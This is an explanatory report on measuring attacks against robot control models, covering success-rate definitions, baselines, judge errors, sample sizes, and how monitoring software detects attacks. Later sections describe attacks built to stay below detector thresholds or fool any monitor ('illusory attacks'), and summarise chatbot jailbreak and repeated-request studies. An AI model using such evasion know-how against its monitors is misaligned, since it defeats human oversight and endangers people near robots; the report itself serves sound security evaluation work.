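Attack A looks twice as effective as attack B at the 0.20 m limit, although only attack B makes the robot touch anyone, which happens twice. A success rate based on a distance limit is hard to interpret unless the paper states the limit.

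The simplest graded alternative is *minimum clearance*, the closest approach in each episode, as in the table's first row. It separates a near miss from contact but doesn't show how fast the knife was moving or how long it stayed close. Peak speed and peak force measure how violent a movement or collision was, but a high peak speed may occur when nobody is nearby.

A *cumulative safety cost* adds up violations over time. One simple version multiplies the depth of each intrusion past the limit by its duration. With the 0.20 m limit, touching someone for a tenth of a second scores 0.20 × 0.1 = 0.02, while holding a knife 0.19 m away for ten seconds scores 0.01 × 10 = 0.10, so the near miss is rated five times worse than the contact. Squaring the depth first reverses the order, giving 0.004 for the contact and 0.001 for the near miss. The tester has to decide how to weigh depth against duration,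 and that choice may not be evident from the total.

A common objection to graded measures is that their meaning depends on the robot's size and power. In the collision example above, a peak speed of 0.55 m/s is within the limit for the robot with an effective mass of 5 kg but over it for the one with 20 kg. Similarly, a clearance of 0.19 m may be ample for a light arm that stops almost at once but far too little for a heavy one. According to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety consultancy, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 has a separate class for very weak robots that pose no significant hazard.

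The objection is correct, but it also applies to yes-or-no scores, because someone has to choose the 0.20 m limit, and a sensible limit for one robot may be wrong for another. Dividing each measurement by the limit for that robot and situation partly solves this. The speed of 0.55 m/s is then 0.87 times the lighter robot's limit and 1.12 times the heavier robot's.

These ratios are only as accurate as the limits used to calculate them. Zanella and colleagues point out that a robot's effective mass changes with its posture and the direction of impact. ISO/TS 15066 approximates it as half the mass of the moving parts plus the payload, which can be too high or too low. If testers publish the clearance, speed and any contact force for each episode, along with the robot's mass and stopping time, readers can apply a different limit without repeating the experiment.

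## Whether the attack caused the failure, and how certain the rate is

Robots also fail without an attacker, so an attack success rate can include failures that the attack did not cause. An *attributable success* is an attack success that would not have occurred without the attack. A single episode runs either with the attack or without it, so testers cannot observe whether a success is attributable. Instead, they estimate how often attributable successes occur by comparing attacked runs with clean ones. Scoring mistakes and chance add to the uncertainty.

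### Subtracting the robot's own failures

Suppose the arm fails the cup task in 40% of clean episodes and 55% of attacked ones. Its clean success rate, S₀, is 60%, and its success rate under attack, S₁, is 45%. A researcher could describe the attack with any of three figures.

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted ASR | 1 − S₁ | 55% |
| Drop in success | S₀ − S₁ | 15 percentage points |
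| Share of successes lost | (S₀ − S₁) / S₀ | 25% |

The drop in success is the net number of failures the attack added per 100 episodes, which is 15 here. The share of successes lost is those 15 failures divided by the 60 episodes the robot would have completed without the attack, or 25%.

Papers define the attack success rate (ASR) differently. For untargeted attacks, *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues) uses the failure rate under attack, 1 − S₁. *SABER* (2026), which studies attacks that reword a robot's instructions, uses the drop in success. In one of its tests, the model X-VLA completed 60.0% of long simulated tasks without an attack and 46.7% with one, so the paper reports an ASR of 13.3%. For the same test, 1 − S₁ would be 53.3%, and the share of successes lost would be 22.2%. Each condition had only 15 episodes, so all three figures describe a fall from nine successes to seven.

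The choice of measure matters less for robots that rarely fail without an attack. If a robot succeeds in 98% of clean episodes and 48% of attacked ones, the three measures are 52%, 50 points and 51%.

The formula for the share of successes lost is correct only if the attack never rescues an episode that would have failed. Suppose the attack spoils 20 of the 60 successful episodes in the cup example but turns 5 of the 40 failures into successes. The arm still succeeds 45 times and the formula still gives 25%, although the attack spoiled a third of the successes. If an attack spoils a share *a* of all episodes and rescues a share *b*, then S₀ − S₁ = a − b, so the formula gives (a − b)/S₀ when the true share of successes lost is a/S₀.

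### Running each episode twice

A tester can count spoiled and rescued episodes separately by using *paired runs*. The robot attempts each episode twice from the same starting conditions, once clean and once under attack. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DMT-Attack*, did this in simulation to test whether natural-looking textures on objects such as tablecloths can disrupt VLAs. Their measure is

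cASR = Σᵢ Cᵢ(1 − Aᵢ) / Σᵢ Cᵢ

Cᵢ is 1 if the robot completes episode i in the clean run and 0 otherwise, and Aᵢ is defined the same way for the attacked run. The result is the share of episodes completed in the clean run that failed in the attacked run.

Their data show that rescues happen. As a control, they used random natural textures not designed to disrupt the robot. In one group of 30 episodes, successes rose from 18 without the texture to 20 with it. Yet 6 of the 18 clean successes became failures, so 8 of the 12 clean failures must have become successes. The share of successes lost is 33% by the paired formula and −11% by the subtraction formula.

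The texture may not have caused some of these changes, because a robot can succeed once and fail the next time in the same situation. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), a study of a low-cost robot arm, ran the same trained models twice on the same object placements with no attacker present. The outcome changed for 40 of 120 placements.

Such noise inflates the paired measure. If an arm has a 60% chance of success in every episode, whatever happened before, and a tester runs 100 clean episodes twice, the second run will on average lose 24 of the 60 successes and rescue 24 of the 40 failures. The paired formula then gives an attack success rate of 40%, even though there was no attack. The subtraction formula gives zero on average because the random changes cancel out, but real rescues also cancel real losses. Publishing all four counts (success or failure, clean or attacked), along with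 the same counts for a control, is safest.

*CALVIN-MAX* (2026), a benchmark that changes the scene while a simulated robot is working, measures noise with a *null control*, which replays a run without changing anything. In preliminary checks, 283 of 293 replays matched the original run exactly, and 290 had the same outcome on every instruction.

Other simulators are less repeatable, even when testers reuse the random seed meant to fix the starting conditions. *Faster and Better?* (2026) found that RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark, can pair the same scene with different instructions under the same seed, and can place clutter differently depending on how many episodes have already run. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) reran a published model with its published seeds, and the scores on three tasks differed from the originals by more than 27%. The study suggests that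 slight changes in lighting and shadows may be responsible.

A second kind of control is a placebo, such as a harmless patch in place of a malicious one. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), the model π0-FAST failed 14.5% of simulated episodes with no patch, 20.8% with a "clean" patch (presumably one without a malicious pattern) and 26.0% with an existing patch attack. Because the study reports untargeted ASR, the attack scores 26.0%. That is 11.5 points above the failure rate with no patch, but only 5.2 points above the rate with a clean one.

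The right baseline depends on the claim. A tester should compare the attack with an empty table to find out whether somebody with a patch can stop the robot, and with the harmless patch to find out whether the malicious pattern adds anything. Neither correction matters much for a very strong attack, such as the best one in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, which made the robot fail every episode.

Targeted attacks also need a baseline, because a robot sometimes does what the attacker wants by accident, or may be unable to do it at all. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) checks for both by running each task with the user's instruction, with an open request for the attacker's goal, and with the attack. The open request shows whether the robot can achieve that goal. Leaving out goals the robot can't achieve makes the test of the attack fairer, but it gives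 a higher success rate than an attacker who chose goals without this check would see.

### A study that kept 59 of 1,199 episodes

Testers can also discard episodes that the robot would fail even without the attack. *Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026) did this in a simulated study of *typographic attacks*, in which printed words make a vision model misidentify an object. A household robot had to find an object, pick it up, carry it to a receptacle and put it down. The attacker placed a sticker with the object's name in the scene, and the attack counted as a success if the robot picked up anything other than the real object.

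The robot performed the task poorly without an attack, and the researchers kept only the episodes in which it reached the final step.

| Result with no attack | Episodes | Kept for the attack test |
|---|---|---|
| Did not find the object | 860 | No |
| Did not pick it up | 159 | No |
| Did not reach the receptacle | 121 | No |
| Failed only to put it down | 49 | Yes |
| Completed the task | 10 | Yes |

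The attack succeeded in 40 of the 59 remaining episodes, or 67.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 55% to 78%.

The sticker probably caused these 40 successes. In 37 of them, the robot picked up the sticker itself, and in the other three it took a knife that was in front of the sticker. In the 19 episodes where the attack failed, the robot behaved just as it had without the sticker, so random variation between runs was probably small.

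However, the 59 episodes are only 4.9% of the total and are unlikely to be typical. The robot may have done well in them because the object was close or in plain view. Those conditions could also make a sticker easier to see, or help the robot find the real object first, so the measured rate could be too high or too low. Dividing the 40 successes by all 1,199 episodes would not correct this, because the researchers did not count attacks on the other 1,140.

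Iranmanesh and Liu call 67.8% an exact figure rather than an estimate, since they kept every episode that met their criterion. It is exact for those 59 runs, but it is an estimate for other homes or objects, and the confidence interval covers only chance, not the effects of selection. The robot was also unusual in that the researchers had added a vision model susceptible to printed text, because its original object detector was not. They confirmed the weakness in another research robot, but only on navigation tasks.

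The researchers' filter was arguably stricter than necessary. They counted an attack as successful once the robot picked up the wrong object, and in the 121 episodes that failed on the way to the receptacle, the unattacked robot had already got past the pickup. They excluded these episodes because they wanted to show the robot delivering a wrong object. Including them would have tripled the pool to 180 episodes and narrowed the interval from about ±12 points to about ±7.

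### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons of attack success rates do not support the conclusions researchers draw from them. They discuss chatbot jailbreaks, but their reasoning applies equally to robots.

They treat a reported ASR as an estimate of an underlying probability. To define that probability, a tester must state what counts as success, which attacker goals the test is meant to represent, and what conditions the attacker works under. Two ASRs can be meaningfully compared if their underlying probabilities are worth comparing and each ASR is a valid measurement of its own probability.

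Drug trials illustrate the first requirement. If one trial reports how many patients survived two years on a new drug, and another reports how many survived three years on an old one, the results do not show which drug is better. Enrolling more patients would make both figures more precise but not comparable.

RoboPAIR's perfect scores on three robots do not meet this requirement, because "success" meant something different on each. Iranmanesh and Liu avoid a similar mistake by declining to compare their 67.8% with an earlier benchmark, which found that printed text lowered the accuracy of vision models by 26 percentage points on average. Their reason is that the benchmark scored single images, while they scored whole episodes.

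Tests often include "harmful" requests that are not clearly harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that another team had written to break OpenAI's rules on political activity. They judged that answering one would clearly break the rules, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. A model that answered all ten would have an attack success rate of 100%, but that rate would be weak evidence about the model's safety.

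### One attempt or the best of many

A *one-shot rate* measures success on a single attempt, and a *best-of-K rate* measures success on at least one of K attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

best-of-K rate = 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

With a 1% chance per attempt, the attacker has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 attempts.

The number 392 comes from a real comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticise. Huang, Gupta and colleagues reported that their jailbreak succeeded on 89% of harmful requests to a Llama 2 model, against 31% for an older method. But their method drew 392 responses to each request and picked the most promising, while the older method drew only one, so the result does not show which method is better.

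Simply repeating a harmful request can be a strong attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent harmful requests to a smaller Llama 2 model without any jailbreak, 50 times each, at a setting that makes responses more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best jailbreak in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model with about 50 attempts, although that study judged success differently.

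The average one-shot rate is not enough to calculate a best-of-K rate, which also depends on how success is spread across the attacker's goals. In the invented example below, both attacks have an average one-shot rate of 1% over 100 goals.

| Attempts per goal | Every goal succeeds 1% of the time | One goal always succeeds, the rest never do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 50 | 39% | 1% |
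| 392 | 98% | 1% |

Somebody attacking a chatbot can start a new conversation after every refusal. Some attacks on robots also get repeated chances. For example, a sticker left in a kitchen keeps working after the attacker leaves. If it has a 1% chance of misleading the robot on each task, and the robot does ten tasks a day, its chance of misleading the robot at least once in 30 days is about 95%, assuming the tasks are independent.

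A single episode can also give the attack several chances. In the typographic study, the robot could see the sticker many times as it moved around, and one misreading was enough because the robot stored the wrong label in its map of the home. The 67.8% is therefore a one-shot rate if each episode counts as one attempt, but it is closer to a best-of-K rate if each camera image does.

Retrying an attack helps only if something changes between attempts. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) describes a simulated VLA that produces the same run whenever it starts from the same state, so an attack that failed once from that state would fail every time. In a real home, light and object positions vary, so an attack that failed once could succeed on a later attempt.

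The attacker's retries also end if somebody notices the attack. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and each failed attempt has a 5% chance of alerting the owner, who then removes the sticker. The attacker's overall chance of success is then 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05), or about 17%, even with unlimited time. Many failed attacks on robots would be easy to notice, such as one that leaves a broken cup on the floor.

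An attacker can avoid that risk by practising on a simulator or another robot first. A tester who does the same must not count the practice runs as results. Suppose four textures each work 50% of the time, and the tester tries each in ten episodes and reports the best score. That score will average about 66%, because the tester picked the luckiest texture. Xia and colleagues avoided this by choosing the best of four textures on one set of starting positions and then measuring its success on others.

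### Mistakes by the judge

Somebody or something has to decide whether each attack succeeded. This *judge* may be a person, a language model or a program that checks object positions in a simulator. If α is the true success rate, the rate that the judge reports will on average be

ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that the judge mistakes for successes.

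Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on two systems both succeed 50% of the time. The judge labels 80% of each system's responses correctly, but it reports success rates of 46% and 60%. These figures imply that on the first system it detects 76% of real successes and counts 16% of failures as successes, while on the second it detects 90% of successes and miscounts 30% of failures. The second system looks less secure only because the judge makes different mistakes on it.

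If testers know both error rates for each system, they can recover the true rate:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 and (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60, which both equal 50%. To find the error rates, testers have to check a sample of the judge's decisions separately for each system. Chouldechova and colleagues say jailbreak studies rarely do this.

The choice of judge can reverse which model appears more vulnerable. In a jailbreak study by Andriushchenko and colleagues, a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36% for the same attack.

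Automatic checks in simulators avoid differences of opinion, but they can have bugs. *Faster and Better?* found that in some tasks in RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen benchmark, the program could mark a saved success as a failure when it was reloaded, because it compared the objects with target positions from a different scene.

On real robots, a person usually judges whether a trial succeeded. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), a study from the Toyota Research Institute, a second group of people rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 trials and disagreed with the original verdict on success in 2.31% of those they rechecked. Errors of this size hardly affect a success rate near 50%, but they can make up a large share of a very low one. If an attack works 2% of the time and the judge wrongly reports success in 2% of failures, the measured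 rate will be about 4%, and half of the reported successes will be false.

### Small samples and clustered trials

Even a perfect judge cannot remove luck from a small sample. The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated experiments. The Wilson interval suits small samples and rates near 0% or 100%. As *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) gives it, the limits for k successes in n trials are

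[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

where p̂ = k/n and z is about 1.96.

| Successes | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0–28% |
| 4 of 10 | 40% | 17–69% |
| 7 of 10 | 70% | 40–89% |
| 40 of 59 | 68% | 55–78% |
| 7 of 7 | 100% | 65–100% |
| 35 of 35 | 100% | 90–100% |

The second row applies to the knife test by Huang, Wang and colleagues, in which a replayed attack turned the knife towards a person in 4 of 10 trials. The attack's true success rate in such replays might be anywhere from a sixth to more than two thirds. The first row matters to defenders because an attack that fails ten times in a row may still work more than a quarter of the time. Ten trials remain common in this field. In September 2026, *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (2026) still reported successes out of ten.

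All these intervals assume the trials are independent. RoboPAIR's 35 successes in 35 trials on each robot came from seven harmful actions with five trials each. If a robot that performs an action once will nearly always perform it again, the four repeats of each action add almost no information, and the result is closer to 7 successes in 7 trials. The lower limit then falls from 90% to 65%.

The truth is probably somewhere in between. A standard approximation for the effective number of trials is

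n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of trials per action and ρ is the correlation between trials of the same action. If ρ is 0.5, the 35 trials are worth about 12, and the lower limit is about 75%. The data cannot reveal ρ in this case, because every trial had the same outcome. More repeats would not help much, whereas more actions would.

Clustering also affects paired comparisons. *McNemar's test* uses only the pairs whose outcomes differ to check whether losses outnumber rescues by more than chance would explain. The random texture described earlier caused 6 losses and 8 rescues, so there is no sign that it harmed the robot overall. In the same 30 episodes, the texture that Xia and colleagues designed to disrupt the robot caused 18 losses and no rescues. If the pairs were independent and the texture had no effect, a split this lopsided would occur about once in 131,000 experiments.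 But the episodes came from ten tasks with three starting positions each, so the 18 losses could have come from as few as six tasks. If each task counted only once, six losses out of six would occur by chance about once in 32 experiments, which is much weaker evidence.

An interval also doesn't show how well an attack would work on tasks outside the test. Averaged over both models and all tasks, the designed textures spoiled 57.9% of clean successes, with an interval of 51.9% to 63.9%. The average for one of the models, π0.5, was 45.6%. Textures chosen using half of the tasks and tested on the other half averaged only 34.7% on π0.5, though some of this difference may be because the second half was harder to attack.

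### Statistical guidance for real robots

Recent guidance on testing robots is mostly about comparing two policies. Evaluators can apply it to attacks by treating the clean robot and the attacked robot as the two policies.

*Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) recommends that researchers report their test conditions, use several measures besides success rate, analyse the results statistically and describe how the robot failed. It does not set a minimum number of trials. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of research on robot hands, the Toyota study set its own standard of 50 trials per task, policy and condition on hardware and 200 in simulation.

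To keep the trials comparable, the Toyota researchers also tested every policy from one starting arrangement, in random order, before moving to the next. The operator matched the scene to a reference picture overlaid on the live camera image and did not know which policy was running. In an attack test, an operator who can see a patch on the table will know which runs are attacks. Placing a harmless patch in the clean runs would solve this and also serve as the placebo.

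Most real-robot experiments are much smaller. Of the 89 papers the survey found with real-robot experiments, 19 never said how many trials they ran. Among the 39 that gave a number for each task or condition, the most common number was ten. For simulated tests, *RoboLab* (2026) warns that ten trials give a success rate near 50% an uncertainty of about 30 percentage points either way, and it advises at least 100 trials per task for conclusions about individual tasks. The survey also calculates that measuring a single rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 trials. For claims about unfamiliar objects, the survey measures sample size in objects instead of trials and recommends 93.

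Pairing reduces the number of trials needed for a comparison. The survey calculates that 57 matched pairs are enough to detect a 20-point difference if the two policies differ in outcome in 30% of pairs. That assumption may be optimistic for attacks on cheap hardware, since *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* found different outcomes in a third of pairs even when nothing had changed. If outcomes differed in half of the pairs, the same calculation would give about 96 pairs.

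Testers can often stop earlier by using a sequential test, which checks the evidence after each trial. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends these tests to graded scores, which give a robot credit for completing part of a task. The survey cites a comparison that took 80 trials when only success and failure were recorded, but 18 with graded scores. The calculation has to account for the stopping rule, because a tester who runs trials until an attack looks effective and then reports an ordinary 95% interval will be wrong more than 5% of the time.

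## Detectability by monitoring software

An attack that usually works may still do little damage if monitoring software detects it in time to stop the robot. Stealth is measured by the trade-off between two rates for a named detector. The *detection rate* is how often the detector raises an alarm during an attack, and the *false-alarm rate* is how often it raises one when there is no attack. Both rates are needed, because a detector that always raises an alarm catches every attack, and one that never does has no false alarms.

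### Residual monitoring

A common kind of detector compares what the robot senses with what it should be sensing. A model of the robot predicts each reading from earlier readings and commands. The difference between the actual reading and the prediction is the *residual*, r. Since every sensor is noisy, the monitor divides the residual by its usual size, squares the result and raises an alarm above a threshold τ:

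(r/σ)² > τ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the residual in normal operation. With several sensors, the left side becomes rᵀΣ⁻¹r, where Σ is the covariance matrix of their residuals in normal operation. This also accounts for sensor errors that tend to rise and fall together.

Suppose a monitor predicts the position of the arm's gripper with a standard deviation of 2 mm. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a threshold of 6.63 gives a false-alarm rate of 1% per sample. The monitor then raises an alarm whenever the gripper seems to be more than 5.2 mm from its predicted position. At ten samples a second, it would raise a false alarm about every ten seconds, and a 30-second episode would have a 95% chance of at least one. Most owners would soon switch the monitor off. To get only one false alarm a day, the threshold must rise to about 23.6, which corresponds to a distance of 9.7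 mm.

Now suppose an attack puts every reading 8 mm from its predicted value, on top of the usual noise.

| Alarm threshold | False alarms | Chance of detection per sample | Chance of detection within one second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2 mm | One every 10 seconds | 92% | Over 99% |
| 9.7 mm | One a day | 19% | 88% |

The attack looks obvious in the first row and fairly stealthy in the second, although only the threshold has changed. The detection rate also depends on the period it covers. With the higher threshold, the monitor misses 81% of the false readings but only 12% of attacks that last a second, assuming independent errors. A detection rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper gives both the false-alarm rate and the period that each rate covers.

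Even a low false-alarm rate can be too high if attacks are rare. Suppose attackers target one episode in 1,000, and a detector catches every attack but also raises an alarm in 3% of clean episodes. About 30 of every 31 alarms will be false.

### Damage below the alarm threshold

Anyone who relies on a detection rate is also assuming that the attack stays the same when the detector's threshold changes. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) considers an attacker who knows the threshold and always stays below it. Every detector then has a detection rate of 0%, so the rate can't be used to compare them. *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols* (Elfar, Zhu and colleagues) describes the same problem in drones, where small, gradual errors can get past detectors that compare several sensors.

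Urbina and colleagues propose two other measures of a detector. The first is the largest deviation an undetected attacker can cause per unit of time, such as how fast the water in a tank can rise above its reported level. A good detector keeps this small. The second is the expected time between false alarms, which should be long. Testers estimate it by dividing the length of a period of normal operation by the number of false alarms in it.

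They used these measures to compare two kinds of test. A single-sample test looks at each residual separately, as in the gripper example. A cumulative test keeps a running total:

Sₖ₊₁ = max(0, Sₖ + |rₖ| − δ)

The allowance δ is slightly larger than the average residual in normal operation, so the total usually stays near zero. A small persistent error makes the total grow until it crosses the alarm threshold. If each prediction in the gripper example starts from the last reported position, a single-sample limit of 5.2 mm would let a false position drift by up to 52 mm a second without an alarm. A cumulative test with an allowance of 2 mm would limit the drift to about 20 mm a second in the long run.

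The experiments took place in a room-sized water-treatment plant, not on a robot. In one experiment, a tank would overflow if the real water level rose 0.3 m above the reported level. The researchers ran 20 undetected attacks, which lasted 40 minutes on average. The single-sample test prevented an overflow only at thresholds that caused many false alarms. The cumulative test could prevent one while raising a false alarm every 170 minutes on average. That average comes from about three false alarms in eight hours of normal operation, so the true average could be anywhere from about 1 to 13 hours.

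Better predictions also slowed undetected attacks. In another part of the plant, an undetected attacker needed less than three minutes to make the water acidic enough to damage equipment when the monitor used a linear model, but more than five minutes when it used the best nonlinear model.

Urbina and colleagues rate simulation as the best setting for measuring damage, because no equipment can break, but the worst for measuring false alarms. Real sensors drift, slip and fail in ways that simulators leave out. Robot studies that test a detector only in simulation therefore probably understate how often it would raise false alarms in a real setting such as a kitchen.

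### Epsilon-stealthiness

All these results depend on the detector. In *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems*, Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta (2017) built on an idea from their 2015 conference paper to develop a measure of stealth that is independent of the detector. They call an attack *strictly stealthy* if no detector can have a detection rate above its false-alarm rate, so no detector does better than guessing.

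They also define a weaker property. As a detector collects more samples, it can usually reduce its false-alarm probability without missing more attacks. An attack is *ε-stealthy* if it limits how fast this can happen. For every detector that keeps its miss rate below a fixed level, the false-alarm probability p after k samples must satisfy

lim sup −(1/k) log p ≤ ε as k → ∞

In the long run, p can't shrink much faster than e^(−εk). With ε = 0.02 and ten samples a second, e^(−εk) is 0.82 after one second and 0.0025 after 30 seconds. These values are only rough guides, because the definition concerns the limit of a very long attack.

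Bai and colleagues then calculate the most damage that an ε-stealthy attack can do. Their measure of damage is the error in the controller's prediction of its sensor readings. With one sensor, the attack can increase the mean squared error by at most (d − 1) times the normal variance of the residual, where d is the solution (1 or larger) of

d = 1 + 2ε + log d

For ε = 0.02, d is about 1.31, so the increase is at most 31% of that variance. For ε = 1, it is at most about 350%, but a good detector would detect such an attack in about a second. For ε = 0, d is 1 and the attack does no damage.

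This last result is reassuring, but it applies only to linear systems with normally distributed noise, where the attacker can replace the motor commands and can't alter the sensor readings. It also defines damage as prediction error, which doesn't show whether the arm hit anyone.

### A limit on every detector

The mathematics behind ε-stealthiness is the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how different two probability distributions are:

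D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

If P describes the readings in normal operation and Q the readings under attack, D(P‖Q) is how strongly an average normal reading favours "no attack" over "attack". It is zero only if the distributions are identical. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality turns it into a limit on every possible detector that sees only these readings:

detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ √(D/2)

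For a divergence of 0.02 (using natural logarithms), the limit is √0.01, or 0.10. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 3% can therefore catch at most 13% of such attacks. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) cites a tighter limit, which lowers that maximum to about 8%.

However, if the samples are independent, their divergences add up, so evidence of an attack accumulates. An attack that shifts the gripper's reported position by 0.4 mm, a fifth of the standard deviation, has a divergence of exactly 0.02 per sample. The table shows how large the gap between the two rates can become at ten samples a second.

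| Length of attack | Total divergence | Limit from Pinsker's inequality | Gap achieved by the best detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds (1 sample) | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 1 second | 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| 10 seconds | 2 | 1 | 0.68 |
| 100 seconds | 20 | 1 | Over 0.99 |

A detector built to look for a particular kind of shift is nearly certain to find it within two minutes, even if the shift is almost invisible in one sample. A paper that reports a divergence needs to specify whether it covers one sample or a whole episode.

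A divergence limit must also specify which distribution comes first. Suppose an attack leaves 99% of readings unchanged and makes the other 1% take a value that never occurs in normal operation. The divergence is about 0.01 with the normal readings first, but infinite with the attacked readings first, because a single impossible reading proves that something is wrong. Bai and colleagues put the attacked readings first and measure divergence per sample, while Franzmeyer and colleagues put the normal readings first and measure it over a whole episode. Both papers call their limit ε, but the two values are not comparable.

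### Illusory Attacks

Franzmeyer and colleagues studied attackers who alter what a simulated agent observes. They define an *ε-illusory attack* as one that reduces the agent's expected reward as far as possible, subject to

D(normal episodes‖attacked episodes) ≤ ε

The distributions cover everything the agent observes and does during an episode. If the divergence is zero, the attack is a *perfect* illusory attack.

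A perfect attack can still do damage, unlike the strictly stealthy attacks in the theory of Bai and colleagues, because this attacker controls what the agent senses. Suppose the cup starts on the left in a third of episodes and on the right in the rest. If an attack always showed the cup on the wrong side, it would appear on the left two thirds of the time, and a monitor could notice the change. If the attack instead misreports every cup on the left but only half of those on the right, the robot is wrong about the cup in two thirds of episodes, but the cup still appears on the left a third of the time, so the monitor sees no change in frequency.

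"Undetectable" here means undetectable from the altered observations alone. If the gripper closes on empty air, a touch sensor the attacker doesn't control would reveal the deception. The researchers recommend protecting the hardware as well as improving detection software.

The attacks were tested on four standard simulated control tasks, against a detector that combined a model trained on normal episodes with a cumulative test. The detector was set to raise a false alarm in about 3% of episodes. The table compares these attacks with SA-MDP, an existing attack that is not designed to avoid detection. Each cell gives the agent's average reward, followed by the share of episodes that the detector flagged.

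| Task | No attack | SA-MDP | ε-illusory | Perfect illusory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 (3.2%) | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (3.6%) | −1,205 (3.0%) |
| CartPole | 500 (3.2%) | 9 (100%) | 11 (3.7%) | 30 (3.1%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 (3.1%) | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (2.9%) |
| Hopper | 958 (2.8%) | −762 (95.6%) | −261 (1.6%) | 679 (3.1%) |

Stealth reduced the attack's damage in every task, but by varying amounts. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole, the ε-illusory attack was almost as destructive as SA-MDP, while the perfect attack on Hopper removed less than a third of the reward. The perfect attacks had more freedom to change each observation, so the last two columns are not quite comparable.

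The results for ε-illusory attacks are weaker evidence of stealth than they look. The researchers adjusted ε to suit the sensitivity of this detector, so a low detection rate was partly a design choice, and a different detector might catch more of the attacks. The true divergence is also hard to calculate in these four tasks, so they controlled an approximation based on how far each observation was from the one the simulator's physics would predict.

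If the detector flags 3.1% of normal HalfCheetah episodes but 0% of attacked ones, the attacked episodes look slightly too normal. A detector could in principle use that difference, although it is only 3.1 percentage points.

Franzmeyer and colleagues also combine damage and stealth in one score by counting the damage as zero in every episode the detector flags. By this measure, SA-MDP is almost worthless and the ε-illusory attack has the highest average. But this scoring treats every alarm as if it came in time to prevent the damage. In CartPole, the agent earns one point for each step the pole stays up, so a reward of 9 means the pole fell after about nine steps, and an alarm on the tenth would have been too late. For a robot holding a knife, the useful figure is the share of attacks the monitor detects before the harm occurs.

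### What a ten-person study can show

The same paper reports a test of whether people could spot the attacks. Ten university students watched a video of Pendulum and a video of CartPole, both working normally. They then watched 18 short clips of Pendulum and 24 of CartPole, with six of each type per system. For each clip, they said whether the system was the same as the one in the video of normal operation.

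| Type of clip | Share marked as different |
|---|---|
| No attack | 34.2% |
| ε-illusory attack | 32.4% |
| SA-MDP attack | 81.4% |
| MNP attack (another existing method, CartPole only) | 83.3% |

Participants clearly noticed the two older attacks. The difference between the first two rows was not statistically significant, and Franzmeyer and colleagues conclude that participants could not tell illusory attacks from normal operation.

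That conclusion is too strong for a study of this size. A non-significant result is compatible with no difference, but it may also be compatible with a fairly large one. The percentages imply about 108 answers for each of the first two rows. The difference between those rows is −2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −14 to +11, so people might mark illusory attacks as suspicious 11 points more often than normal clips. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference was about 18 points or more. Detecting a 10-point difference with the same probability would take about 370 answers per row.

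Even these figures are optimistic because they treat every answer as independent, but one cautious participant may mark many clips as different. The published percentages also fit answers from nine participants better than answers from ten. The paper's margins of error are not useful because each is a third of its estimate. For SA-MDP, the result is 81.4% ± 27.2, a range that extends past 100%.

To show that people can't detect an attack, researchers should decide in advance how small a difference is negligible and check that the whole confidence interval lies within that margin. This study could just about support a margin of 15 points, but not 10. It also provides little evidence about whether people would detect the attack in longer clips, since the CartPole clips were only ten frames long.

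### Action consistency and action deviation

Some robot studies measure how unusual the robot's motion is without naming a detector. Huang, Wang and colleagues use two such measures in their *ANNIE* benchmark. *Action consistency* (AC) is the angle between one action and the next, so a lower value means smoother motion, despite the name. *Action deviation* (AD) compares the attacked actions with those the policy would otherwise have chosen. Low values on both are supposed to indicate a stealthy attack.

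| Policy | AC across nine tasks | AD across nine tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Baku | 0.73 to 10.3 | 0.08 to 2.08 |
| ACT | 0.01 to 0.24 | 0 to 0.03 |

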